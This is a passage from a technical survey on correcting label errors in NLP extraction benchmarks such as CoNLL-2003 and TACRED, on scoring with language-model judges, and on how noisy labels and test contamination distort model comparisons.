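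Anyone who changes a labelling rule also has to apply it everywhere. Rücker and Akbik found that CoNLL-CODAIT labels "Australia" as a location in one sentence about a sports team and as an organisation in another. It also relabelled "BOSTON" in "CALGARY AT BOSTON" but not "NEW YORK" in "LA CLIPPERS AT NEW YORK". A model that follows either rule consistently will lose points on such data. CoNLL++ and CoNLL# kept the location label for the second team in listings like these, because the training data labels it that way.

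CoNLL# also corrects errors that annotators could not have avoided, such as the sentence break inside "National Basketball Association". In 43 of the 59 sports reports made up of tables, a processing error had split the headline into two sentences, always between the 16th and 20th characters. CoNLL-CODAIT had fixed 26 faulty sentence breaks in the test set, and CoNLL# fixed more than 60.

One graduate student made the final decisions for CoNLL#, so it is not a neutral standard for judging the other corrected versions. By Rueda and colleagues' counts, it differs from CleanCoNLL on 622 tokens, more than it does from the uncorrected original. Papers that report a score on "corrected CoNLL-2003" therefore need to name the version. Even the name may not be enough, because another group later reused "CoNLL++" for a set of newer articles.

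### Relabelling all of TACRED

Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, had crowd workers relabel every example instead of only the suspect ones. They first looked for faults in the original procedure, in which workers chose from a list of relations that fitted the types marked for the two phrases, such as person and city. In a sample of 1,000 examples, about 5% had a wrong type. For example, "Thomas More Law Center" was marked as a person, so the list could not contain the right relation.

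Stoica and colleagues merged the 27 combinations of types into eight broader groups, such as a person and any kind of place. This made the right relation more likely to be on the list even when a type was wrong. Workers saw at most nine relations at a time and could also answer that the types were wrong.

Workers needed at least 500 completed tasks, an approval rate of at least 95%, and a perfect score on a test for each group. Some passed the test and then answered at random to save time. To catch them, Stoica and colleagues made one sentence in five a check with a known answer, and accepted work only from workers who got more than 80% of these checks right. This removed about 10% of the workers. Kappa rose from 0.54 in the original dataset to 0.77.

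The new labels differ from the old ones in 23.9% of sentences. Three quarters of the changes replaced "no relation" with a relation. Stoica and colleagues call the old labels incorrect, and Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, repeat 23.9% as TACRED's share of incorrect examples. But some of the changes follow from new definitions:

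| TACRED | Re-TACRED |
|---|---|
| Alternate names of a person | Identity, which also covers pronouns, as in "Holly" and "her" |
| Member of an organisation, or owned by it | A single "member of" relation |
| Has members, or has subsidiaries | A single "members" relation |
| Place of headquarters | Any place where the organisation has a branch or office |
| "A native of Potomac" can mean birth or residence | Birth only |

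Sentences that link a person to a pronoun for the same person make up nearly 10% of TACRED. Their original labels were a mixture of "other family" and "no relation". If nearly all of them now have the identity label, this redefinition accounts for about two fifths of the changed labels. Alt and colleagues estimated from their relabelling that 7% to 18% of test labels are wrong, which is a better guide to how often the original labels break TACRED's own rules.

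Stoica and colleagues also removed 1,058 sentences that were not in English and about 13,700 others. They removed the others after finding that workers disagreed most when a marked phrase covered only part of a name, such as "Champions" in "Champions League". The test is probably easier without these examples, so a higher score on Re-TACRED is only partly due to cleaner labels.

### What to correct, and what happens to older results

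Researchers who correct only the test set can rescore old systems without retraining them, provided that someone kept the outputs. The organisers of the 2003 competition had published the outputs of all 16 systems, so Reiss and colleagues could rescore every one. They also planned to retest the ten best recent models but could reproduce only three. For the others, they got no reply to requests for code, found no usable instructions, or had other technical problems.

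If the training labels change as well, as in CleanCoNLL, Re-TACRED and Re-DocRED, a fair comparison requires retraining every model and leaves out many older results. But the retrained models no longer lose points for patterns learned from bad labels. On the relations that Re-TACRED did not redefine, SpanBERT scored 78.9% after training on the old labels and 84.9% after training on the new ones.

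Keeping the old annotation conventions makes a change in score easier to interpret, because every changed label is meant to correct a mistake. Changing the conventions can make the data more useful. For instance, someone looking for all the sports teams in a set of articles benefits from having Japan and Chicago labeled as the same type. But an older model then loses points for following the conventions it was trained on, and a new model can gain points without being any better at extraction.

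Correctors can reduce this problem by publishing their corrections separately from the changes that come from new rules. Rücker and Akbik released their labels both with and without phase 3. Reiss and colleagues published a list of their changes with notes on each, which someone could use to apply the corrections without the new rules.

Correcting a test set also requires deciding how to label ambiguous cases. In "fellow Queenslander Daniel Herbert", "Queenslander" could refer to a place or a sports team. CleanCoNLL keeps one label per name but suggests allowing several in future. Klie and colleagues point out that deciding whether a label is wrong is often much easier than finding the single right one, which supports listing every label that is not wrong. Accepting more labels for the same span can raise a model's score but never lower it, so old outputs need rescoring before being compared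 with new ones. Stoica and colleagues avoided the issue by narrowing definitions and dropping unclear sentences, which keeps scoring simple but removes some of the difficulty of real text.

### When a model helps to correct its own test

If a model's disagreements determine which labels people review, the corrected test set can favour that model. Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, 60 of them mislabelled. Two equally good models, A and B, each get 50 of the 940 correctly labelled items wrong. On the 60 mislabelled items, each model gives the right answer for 40 and repeats the annotators' mistake for the other 20.

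Reviewers now check every item on which A disagrees with the gold label, and they make no mistakes. They correct the 40 labels that A got right. The other 20 wrong labels stay, because A agreed with them. If B was right on those 20, the scores come apart:

| | True accuracy | Score on the original labels | Score on the corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, which flagged the labels | 93% | 91% | 95% |
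| Model B | 93% | 91% | 91% |

Human reviewers can't correct a label that nobody shows them, so the usual reply to this objection, that people made the final decision, is not enough. Reviewers clearly did not just accept what the models proposed, since Reiss and colleagues' reviewers rejected 73% of the flags and CleanCoNLL's rejected 86% in the second round. But in the example, every human decision is right and A still gains an unfair lead of 4 points.

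Corrections may be biased towards the model's answer. CleanCoNLL's annotators could see which label came from the model and which from the gold annotation. Rücker and Akbik did this to make patterns of error easier to spot. They were also the annotators, and acknowledge that this may have led them to change labels in doubtful cases.

It is unclear how much circularity has affected real scores. The type of tagger that flagged labels in CleanCoNLL's first round gained 3.0 points when Rücker and Akbik retrained and tested it on the new labels, but a tagger with a different design gained 3.2. That is somewhat reassuring, although both were built on the same language model and may miss the same errors. The 16 competition systems that helped Reiss and colleagues find errors all scored slightly lower on the corrected test set, so any advantage from having flagged the labels was evidently smaller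 than the losses from other changes, such as the new rule for national teams.

The safest way to correct a small test set is to have people check all of it, as Wang and colleagues did for CoNLL++. For a larger one, correctors can use several very different models to flag labels, leave those models out of later rankings, and hide the source of each suggestion from the reviewers. They should also check a random sample of the labels that no model flagged.

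## Scoring by meaning with a language-model judge

Correcting a test set takes a lot of human work. An approach that takes less work keeps the gold annotation unchanged and uses a language model, called the judge, to decide whether each answer is right. String-based soft matching can detect that "Keller" is part of "Marta Keller", but a judge can also recognise that two differently worded relations state the same fact.

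### Two questions for the judge

A judge can decide whether an output means the same as a gold label or whether the text supports it. Take this invented passage:

> At a meeting in London, Northgate Bank named Priya Nair as chief executive. Tom Adler, who held the post before her, will stay on as an adviser.

Suppose a model returns three relations where the annotators recorded two: "Priya Nair, chief executive of, Northgate Bank" and "Tom Adler, former chief executive of, Northgate Bank".

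| Model output | Exact match | Same meaning as a gold label | Supported by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya Nair, runs, Northgate Bank | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tom Adler, will advise, Northgate Bank | No | No | Yes |
| Northgate Bank, has its head office in, London | No | No | No |
| Precision | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Recall | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| F1 | 0% | 40% | 57% |

The first output is a harmless paraphrase, and the second is a correct fact that the annotators left out. The third is a plausible guess, since London appears in the passage only as the location of the meeting.

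Comparing meanings raises both precision and recall, because accepting a paraphrase removes a false positive and a false negative. Checking outputs against the text can raise only precision. It can't measure recall, because it doesn't look for facts that the model missed. A model that returned one obvious fact per document would get perfect precision from this check. The last column therefore takes its recall from the comparison with gold.

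A wrong gold label also affects the two questions differently. If the annotators had wrongly recorded Adler as the new chief executive, a judge comparing the answer's meaning with the label would reject the correct answer, while a judge checking the answer against the text would accept it. Recall would be lower either way, because the wrong label would still count as a fact the model missed.

### RAEE: judging extracted events

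Lu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Exact Match*, introduced RAEE, a scoring method for event extraction that combines the two questions:

1. The judge receives the text, the gold labels, the model's predictions, a description of the event types and a list of rules.
2. To measure precision, it explains its reasoning and then accepts or rejects each prediction. It can accept a prediction that matches no gold label if the text supports it.
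3. To measure recall, it decides whether each gold label has a counterpart among the predictions.
4. Precision is the share of predictions accepted, and recall is the share of gold labels with a counterpart. F1 combines them in the usual way.

Precision and recall use the same true-positive count under exact match, but their counts can differ in RAEE. If the judge accepts 9 of 10 predictions but finds counterparts for only 6 of 12 gold labels, precision is 90%, recall is 50% and F1 is 64%.

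Under the rules, the judge should accept pronouns, missing modifiers and predictions that are more reasonable than the gold label, and reject triggers for events that did not happen. Researchers can change these rules to suit a dataset.

To test the judges, Lu and colleagues sampled 800 items, leaving out answers that had already passed exact match. Three annotators judged the sampled items using the same instructions as the models. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human judgements.

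| | Average annotator | GPT-4o | String similarity | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event triggers, precision | 89% | 78% | 51% | 29% |
| Event triggers, recall | 97% | 87% | 85% | 72% |
| Event arguments, precision | 94% | 85% | 64% | 31% |
| Event arguments, recall | 97% | 84% | 76% | 55% |

Exact match rejects everything in this sample, so its 29% agreement with human judgements on trigger precision implies that people accepted about 71% of the predictions. GPT-4o was much closer to the human judgements but still disagreed with them on about one trigger prediction in five. For trigger recall, GPT-4o was only slightly better than string similarity, because most triggers are single words.

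### How far RAEE moved scores and rankings

Lu and colleagues then used GPT-4o to rescore published systems. These are the average F1 scores for event triggers on seven datasets:

| System | Exact match | RAEE |
|---|---|---|
| OneIE | 69.0% | 83.7% |
| Tagprime-C | 68.8% | 85.5% |
| CEDAR | 65.0% | 80.4% |
| DEGREE | 63.7% | 84.3% |
| Query&Extract | 63.3% | 82.1% |

DEGREE rose from fourth place to second, and OneIE fell from first to third. But the two are only 0.6 points apart under RAEE, too little to rank them confidently given how often the judge disagreed with people.

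Precision rose more than recall, as expected when a judge accepts facts that annotators left out. The difference between the two gains was largest on M2E2, a set of news texts and images, where Tagprime-C's precision rose from 46% to 94% and its recall only from 62% to 65%. Either the annotators had missed many events or the judge was too lenient, and the scores alone can't show which.

Some of the accepted answers were clearly correct. In a sentence about airstrikes hitting "military forces and other strategic targets", the annotators had marked only the military forces as a target. But the prompts gave the judge very little guidance on each event type. One description reads "The event is related to contact meet." A judge with only that description might also accept "held" as the trigger in "held a meeting", although under the ACE guidelines the trigger is "meeting".

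Language models' scores changed the most, though those scores are now mainly of historical interest. On a sample of event arguments, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 15.9% to 77.9%, while that of PAIE, a fine-tuned system, rose from 67.8% to 87.9%, which narrowed the gap between them from 52 points to 10.

GPT-4o was judging its own answers as well as those of Claude 3 Opus. Under exact match, GPT-4o scored 15.9% and Claude 3 Opus 20.2%, but with GPT-4o as the judge, the scores were 77.9% and 72.7%. GPT-4o may have found more correct arguments but worded them differently from the reference labels, or it may have scored answers higher when they used its own wording. A second judge from another company would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

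RAEE also needs a fixed list of event types. *SEOE* (2025) proposes a similar method for open-ended event detection, where the types and their definitions vary widely.

### GenRES: scoring relations with less reliance on gold

Exact match is even less useful when a model can name relations in its own words. In *GENRES*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 extract as many relations as it could from New York Times texts, with no fixed list of relation types. Its precision and recall under exact match were both 0%.

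Their method, GenRES, replaces the single score with five:

| Score | What it measures | Needs gold labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Factualness | Share of relations that a language model finds supported by the text | No |
| Completeness | Share of gold relations with a sufficiently similar output | Yes |
| Topical similarity | Whether the relations cover the same topics as the text | No |
| Uniqueness | Share of pairs of relations that are not near-duplicates | No |
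| Granularity | Whether the relations are specific enough, or could be split further | No |

GPT-3.5's relations scored 84.0% for factualness and 53.4% for completeness. The fact-checker was the same model, so the first figure may be too high.

Some gold relations were plainly wrong. The annotation treated Barrick Gold, a mining company, as a person who had lived in Toronto and had Peter Munk as an adviser. A correct model would omit these relations, which would lower its completeness score but not its factualness score.

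The fact-checker found support for only 84.1% of the gold relations in that dataset and 94.4% of those in DocRED. GPT-4's relations scored higher than the gold relations on all six datasets tested. GPT-4 could choose easy facts to report, while the annotators had to look for particular relations, so its higher scores don't show that it is a better annotator. The checker may also have rejected some correct gold relations.

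The completeness score in GenRES doesn't depend on the order of a relation's three parts, so "Acme, owns, Borel" matches "Borel, owns, Acme" perfectly. This happens because GenRES represents each part as a list of numbers and adds the three lists together. Jiang and colleagues recommend joining the lists end to end when direction matters.

People's preferences on 100 samples mostly ranked the models in the same order as GenRES. This supports using GenRES to compare models, but doesn't show that any particular verdict is correct.

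### A recent use on scientific papers

Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026) used a language-model judge to score details that models had extracted from 52 scientific articles. The judge compared each output with a gold label from the same article and chose one of four verdicts: exact, too detailed, not detailed enough, or no match. Strict scoring counts only exact matches as correct. Medium scoring also counts answers that are too detailed, and lenient scoring adds those that are not detailed enough. If the gold label is "children aged 5–18 years", the answer "children" is correct only under lenient scoring.

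The table shows the average F1 of five models, including GPT-5.4.

| What the models extracted | Strict | Medium | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detail, such as the country or sample size | 53.4% | 65.5% | 78.2% |
| Linked details, such as a population and its sample size | 20.7% | 42.7% | 71.3% |
| Variables linked to units, methods or results | 35.8% | 42.5% | 47.2% |

The level of detail accounts for about 50 points in the second row but only 11 in the third, so the models' low scores on variables mostly reflect missing or wrong information, at least as measured against these labels.

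To check the judge, two annotators independently labelled 100 of its comparisons without seeing its verdicts. They agreed on 93%. Where they agreed, the judge gave the same verdict 85% of the time (kappa 0.80). With about 93 cases, the 85% has a margin of error of around 7 points, and it leaves out the cases that people found hardest.

One person, the study's first author, produced and rechecked the gold labels. Tan, D'Souza and Auer warn that their human check "validates the LLM judge, not the gold data". The two annotators compared outputs with labels and did not reread the articles. If a label gives a sample size of 120 and the article gives 210, a perfect judge will still reject the answer 210.

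In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared language-model judges with people on question answering, using questions whose answers appear in a text. They first removed 39 of the 200 questions because the gold answers were wrong. On the remaining 161, the best judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.85 with human verdicts, compared with 0.22 for exact match. This result does not show how the judge would handle the questions with wrong gold answers.

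### How judges go wrong

Judges can be too lenient about partial answers. In Ho and colleagues' test, the best judge agreed closely with people on numbers (correlation 0.90) but much less on job titles (0.35). It accepted "hip hop artist" when the gold answer was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician", which in extraction would hide two missing occupations.

The design of the judging task also affects the judge's accuracy. In *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction*, Laskar, Jahan and colleagues (2025) found that judges usually agreed with people less than half the time. But each judge had to count all the relations in a free-form answer and how many were correct, and a mistake in either number made the whole verdict wrong. The judges were also small or low-cost models. Having the extraction model return its answers in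 a fixed format improved the judges' performance by about 15% on average.

Judging one pair at a time is easier. In *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025), a program first paired each extracted relation with its most likely gold counterpart. The language-model judge then only had to decide whether the two meant the same thing. It agreed with people on 95% of 150 pairs.

Favouritism towards similar models is harder to measure, because a judge may prefer answers from its own model family when they are in fact better, a difficulty that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses. Ho and colleagues looked for cases where a model accepted its own answer and six other judges all rejected it. These made up less than 1% of the answers that failed exact match for three of the four models tested, and 5.8% for the smallest Llama model. Ho and colleagues suggest that a visible gold answer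 leaves little room for favouritism. This finding may not apply to factualness scores, where the judge checks an answer only against the text and sees no gold answer.

Showing a judge an existing decision can make its ratings less reliable. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026), judges rated a system's decisions about whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. Judges that saw the system's decision often failed to tell right decisions from wrong ones, and sometimes rated the wrong ones higher. Models that made the decision without seeing the system's answer did much better. A judge may similarly defer to a wrong gold label, so it is safer to have the judge check the text before it sees the label.

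The prompt can also affect scores. Without RAEE's detailed rules, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell by 1 to 4 points. In Ho and colleagues' simpler task, rewording the prompt made little difference.

Even an unchanged judge can be inconsistent. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two chatbots' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with the same model version and settings. The overall score moved by about one point, but the verdict changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Extraction judges may be more consistent when they have a gold label to compare with, but anyone using individual verdicts to correct labels should run the judge more than once.

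Taking a majority vote of a judge's repeated runs doesn't necessarily help much. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that a small judge's accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2% with five votes, because it kept making the same mistakes.

### Checking and correcting a judge's score

A sample of outputs that people have also judged can be used to correct the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that works for precision. Let *c* be the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, and *r* the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. Then:

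judged precision = true precision × *c* + (1 − true precision) × (1 − *r*)

true precision = (judged precision + *r* − 1) / (*c* + *r* − 1)

If the judge accepts 90% of correct outputs and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, a model with a true precision of 50% will appear to have 60%, and one with 90% will appear to have 84%. The judge's errors raise the weaker model's score and lower the stronger one's, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 24.

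If this judge accepts 70% of a model's outputs, the corrected precision is 67%. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs in the human-checked sample, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, even if the test set is very large. Recall needs a separate sample of gold labels, where people decide for each label whether the model found a counterpart.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small samples can make such corrections unstable. A correction estimated from one model's outputs may also be wrong for another model, for example if the judge is more lenient towards fluent paraphrases and one model produces more of them.

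Researchers should also keep the judge fixed. Companies update and retire their models, which Laskar and colleagues see as a serious problem for reproducing results. Researchers can avoid this by using a judge with downloadable weights. When a change is unavoidable, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends first testing the new judge on a fixed set of examples. If its scores all differ from the old judge's by a similar amount, researchers can adjust for the difference. If it ranks the examples differently, they need to rescore the old outputs, and if its scores no longer separate good answers from bad, they shouldn't use it.

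Publishing the exact-match score next to the judged one gives readers a figure that anyone can reproduce. Publishing the individual verdicts also lets readers check the answers that the judge accepted without an exact match.

To save money, Ho and colleagues suggest running the judge only on answers that fail exact match. In their tests, this gave nearly the same scores as judging every answer. But like an audit that covers only disagreements, a judge used this way can only raise a model's score.

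## Comparing models on an imperfect benchmark

People often use a benchmark to choose between two models, and for that purpose the difference between the scores matters more than either score. Label errors can distort this difference even though both models are scored against the same labels. Random errors leave the models in the right order on average but make the difference look smaller. Errors that follow a pattern can rank the worse model first.

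### Random mistakes shrink differences

On a two-way task, a model's observed accuracy is *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*), where *a* is its true accuracy and *e* is the share of labels that are wrong at random. Because *e* is the same for every model, the measured difference between two models is their true difference multiplied by 1 − 2*e*.

If 8% of the labels in a two-label task are wrong, the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by 0.84. Models with true accuracies of 92% and 90% then score 85.28% and 83.60%, a difference of 1.68 points instead of 2. With many possible labels, a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label, so the factor is closer to 1 − *e*, where *e* is the share of labels that are wrong, and the difference would be about 1.84 points.

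A smaller gap between two models takes more data to detect, because the margin of error hardly shrinks with the gap. It depends mainly on how often the models give different answers. If they differ on 6% of items, a 2-point gap reaches the usual 95% threshold with about 570 items, while a 1.68-point gap needs about 810.

To find out which of two models is better, people need to judge only the items on which the models differ. Suppose the models differ on 60 items in a test of 1,000 items with two possible labels. On the other 940, both models are right or both are wrong, so correcting those labels would change both scores equally. If the judges find that the first model was right on 40 of the 60 items and the second on 20, the true difference is 2 points, however noisy the original labels were.

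### Patterned mistakes can reverse a ranking

Suppose annotators mislabelled 60 of 1,000 names in the same way, and a fine-tuned model has learned to repeat the error but a zero-shot model has not.

| | Fine-tuned model | Zero-shot model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 940 correctly labelled names | 900 | 890 |
| Right on the 60 mislabelled names | 15 | 55 |
| Repeats the annotators' mistake | 45 | 5 |
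| True accuracy | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Score against the gold labels | 94.5% | 89.5% |

The zero-shot model is 3 points better but scores 5 points lower. Wrong labels can move the gap between two models by at most twice their share of the data, or 12 points here. That would happen if one model repeated every labeling mistake and the other repeated none.

Patterns in the labels can also favour one technique over another among fine-tuned models. In *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction*, Zhou and Chen (2021) compared plain markers around the two entities in each TACRED sentence with markers that also gave the entity types, such as "person" and "city". They repeated the comparison on a cleaner part of the test set, leaving out every example whose relation differs between TACRED and Re-TACRED. The table shows how many F1 points the types added.

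| Model | TACRED | Cleaner part of TACRED | Re-TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| BERT-large | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The models in the middle column were still trained on the original labels, so the smaller gain comes from the choice of test examples. Zhou and Chen suspect that some annotators chose a relation from the two phrases without reading the whole sentence. Someone who sees a person and a city may guess that the person lives there, and a model given the entity types can learn the same association.

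Scores on the cleaner examples are also higher, which leaves less room for improvement. As a share of the points still needed for a perfect score, the gain from entity types fell from 10% to 3% for BERT-base and from 13% to 7% for RoBERTa-large, but stayed at 11% for BERT-large. The noisy labels probably exaggerated the benefit of entity types, but by less than a comparison of the raw point gains suggests.

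The ranking of some models changed too. SpanBERT, which replaces both phrases with their types, beat BERT-large with plain markers on TACRED, 70.8% to 69.7%, but lost to it on Re-TACRED, 85.3% to 89.2%. Cleaner labels may not be the only reason, because Re-TACRED's new identity relation, as in "Holly" and "her", is hard to recognise for a model that cannot see the two phrases.

### CoNLL-2003 before and after correction

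The table shows results from Rueda and colleagues, who corrected only the test set to make CoNLL#, and from Rücker and Akbik, who also corrected the training data to make CleanCoNLL.

| Model | Corrected version | Retrained on corrected labels? | F1, original | F1, corrected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUKE | CoNLL# | No | 94.44 | 97.10 | 2.66 |
| ASP-T0-3B | CoNLL# | No | 93.88 | 96.50 | 2.62 |
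| XLM-R FLERT | CoNLL# | No | 93.64 | 95.98 | 2.34 |
| Biaffine | CleanCoNLL | Yes | 93.84 | 97.08 | 3.24 |
| FLERT | CleanCoNLL | Yes | 93.94 | 96.98 | 3.04 |
| ACE | CleanCoNLL | Yes | 93.56 | 95.89 | 2.33 |
| Flair | CleanCoNLL | Yes | 92.77 | 94.21 | 1.44 |

The three models ranked in the same order on CoNLL# as on the original labels, but the gap between first and last grew from 0.80 to 1.12 points. The relative difference in remaining error also grew. LUKE's shortfall from 100% was 13% smaller than XLM-R FLERT's on the original labels and 28% smaller on the corrected ones.

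The spread grew more on CleanCoNLL, from 1.2 to 2.9 points. Flair, the oldest of the four designs, gained the least. On the original labels, three years of newer designs appeared to have brought only about one point. Biaffine and FLERT swapped places, but they are only 0.1 points apart on both versions, which on the original labels is less than the variation between training runs of the same model.

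The CoNLL# scores measure how well existing models, trained on noisy labels, perform when tested on better labels. The CleanCoNLL scores measure how well each model design performs when it is trained on better labels as well, and they also reflect that version's new rule for labeling national teams. LUKE's 97.10 and Biaffine's 97.08 are therefore not comparable.

Corrections do not always raise scores. Rücker and Akbik also trained and tested the four designs on the earlier revision that CleanCoNLL started from. None gained more than 0.5 points, and ACE's score fell slightly. That revision applied its new rules inconsistently, which may have cancelled out the benefit of the corrections.

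Correcting labels can also change which model is best for a particular use, even when the overall ranking stays the same. Rueda and colleagues measured recall on names that do not appear in the training data. On the original labels, XLM-R FLERT had the highest recall, at 92.4%, compared with 91.9% for LUKE and 91.6% for ASP-T0-3B. On the corrected labels in CoNLL#, it had the lowest, at 94.0%, compared with 94.6% for the other two. The differences are small, but the correction removes the reason to choose XLM-R FLERT for unfamiliar names.

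### Are language models much better than their scores?

If wrong labels penalise zero-shot models more than fine-tuned ones, language models could be much better than benchmarks imply. The strongest evidence for this comes from a related task, judging whether one text is factually consistent with another. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) studied four datasets for this task. Where the combined answer of four language models differed from the label, two experts reread the item without seeing either answer. They found wrong labels in 6% to 21% of the sampled items, depending on the dataset.

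With the corrected labels, GPT-4 rose from third to first of nine models, and its AUC increased from 0.81 to 0.93. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model fine-tuned on the original labels, fell from second to eighth. Another fine-tuned model, which had first been trained on a related task, fell only from first to second, close behind GPT-4.

The experts did not check labels that the language models had agreed with, so the correction could only help the models' combined answer. GPT-4o was not one of the four models behind that answer, but its AUC still rose from 0.81 to 0.91, which suggests that this bias does not explain the whole gain. However, GPT-4o may share many mistakes with GPT-4, which was one of the four, so the correction may have favoured it too.

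Wrong labels cannot explain the whole 22.3-point gap that Han and colleagues found on CoNLL-2003 between zero-shot GPT-4 and the best fine-tuned system, which scored higher. Even if all 9.4% of the test labels that CleanCoNLL changed had been wrong, they could account for at most about 19 points, and only if GPT-4 had been right about every changed label and the fine-tuned system had repeated every original one. The trained model that Rücker and Akbik audited repeated only about two thirds of those original labels, which lowers the limit to roughly 13 points, so at least 9 points must have another cause.

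Missing instructions are one such cause. Five worked examples raised GPT-4's score from 72.3% to 78.5%. Results for GPT-3.5 in *DE-NER* (2026) fit this explanation. With an ordinary prompt, the model scored 91% on people, 72% on locations, 59% on organisations and 21% on miscellaneous names, the type whose rules are hardest to guess. Questioning the model in a dialogue raised its score on miscellaneous names to about 50% without changing any labels.

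*Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* offers a more direct test because it used both the original CoNLL-2003 and the corrected CleanCoNLL. Given five examples, eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters scored far below their own fine-tuned versions on both datasets, so correcting the labels did not close the gap. When fine-tuned on the original data, the models averaged 93.6%. These models are small, so the result does not show how far a current frontier model would fall short.

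Stronger models have come much closer to trained systems. On the legal texts of IntLawNER, Skura and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% without examples and beat the best trained model when given five. The same five examples raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 14.8 points, moving it from near the bottom to second place. Skura and colleagues conclude that Sonnet already had the ability but needed examples of where the annotators drew boundaries. Its score may also have benefited from the fact that another Claude model drafted the labels.

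In *Improving NER State-of-the-Art for Latvian*, Llama 3.1 405B scored 81.3% zero-shot, close to the previous record of 82.6% on the same dataset. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 84% with a few examples, but on a cleaned subset, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the model rather than from easier or cleaner data.

A fair test would score the same answers from a strong current model against both versions of the labels. Sun did this for relation extraction with GPT-5.2, and the model's F1 was slightly lower against the more complete labels of Re-DocRED.

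Adding more examples to the prompt can raise scores substantially. In *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Llama 3.1 70B scored between 31% and 51% on four datasets with no examples and between 52% and 90% with 500. The model learns the annotation rules from these examples, but it can also learn the annotators' habits, so its score has some of the same weaknesses as a fine-tuned model's.

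These results support a weaker version of the claim. Zero-shot scores often understate what a language model can do, but label errors only partly explain why.

### When a model has seen the test labels

A model that has memorised the test labels of CoNLL-2003 will reproduce their errors, so it would score close to 100% on the original labels but only about 91% on CleanCoNLL. A model that labelled the entities correctly would score higher on CleanCoNLL than on the original labels.

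Comparing scores before and after correcting the labels is a simple check for contamination. Rueda and colleagues suspected that their three models had already seen the data, but each gained more than 2 points on CoNLL#, so they can't have memorised most of the labels that the correction changed. They may still have benefited from seeing the text or some of the labels.

A more sensitive check is to count how often a model repeats labels known to be wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) did this with 114 models on multiple-choice and human-preference tests. They flagged items where stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to choose the reference answer, which usually means the reference is wrong. Of the 200 items with the strongest signal, 95% were mislabelled.

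Skywork-Reward V2, a model designed to rate other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. It was trained on about 40 million pairs of answers from public data, which may have included test items. Its developers, or the people who created its training data, may also have tuned too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel point out that the answers alone are not enough to tell which of these explains the high agreement.

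In extraction, such a check should leave out labelling mistakes that recur in the training data. A fine-tuned model can label "BUFFALO" as a location because the training data does so, without having seen the test set. One-off mistakes, such as a single team labelled as a place, are stronger evidence that a model has seen the test set. The count also needs a comparison with other models, because a misleading sentence can lead a model to the same mistake the annotator made.

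*Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* replaced the type names with the letters A to D and fine-tuned the models on the new labels. Average F1 changed by less than 0.2 points, which shows that the models do not depend on the familiar type names. This is weaker evidence against contamination, because a model that has memorised "Tasmania, location" can easily learn to write "Tasmania, C". The low scores with only five examples are better evidence that these models had not memorised the test set.

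### What to report with a score

A published comparison should include enough detail for readers to judge whether the labels could have changed the result:

- **The data version.** Give its exact name and source, and say whether any model learned from the original or corrected training labels.
- **The instructions.** Publish the prompt, say whether the model received the annotation guidelines, and count every labelled example used in the prompt or to tune it.
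- **The matching rule.** State the rule precisely and include the exact-match score.
- **The audit.** Give the number of disagreements that people checked, how they chose them, and the share in which the gold label was wrong, with an interval. Report any check of agreements separately.
- **Scores on both label sets.** Score the same answers against the original and corrected labels, and give an interval for the difference between models.

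The main results for an invented model might read: "Prompted zero-shot with the full guidelines, the model scored an exact-match F1 of 84.1% on the original CoNLL-2003 test set and 86.0% on CoNLL#. In a blind review of 100 randomly chosen disagreements between the model and the original labels, the gold label was wrong in 22 (95% interval 15% to 31%)." Publishing the model's answers as well would let other researchers rescore them when someone releases better labels.
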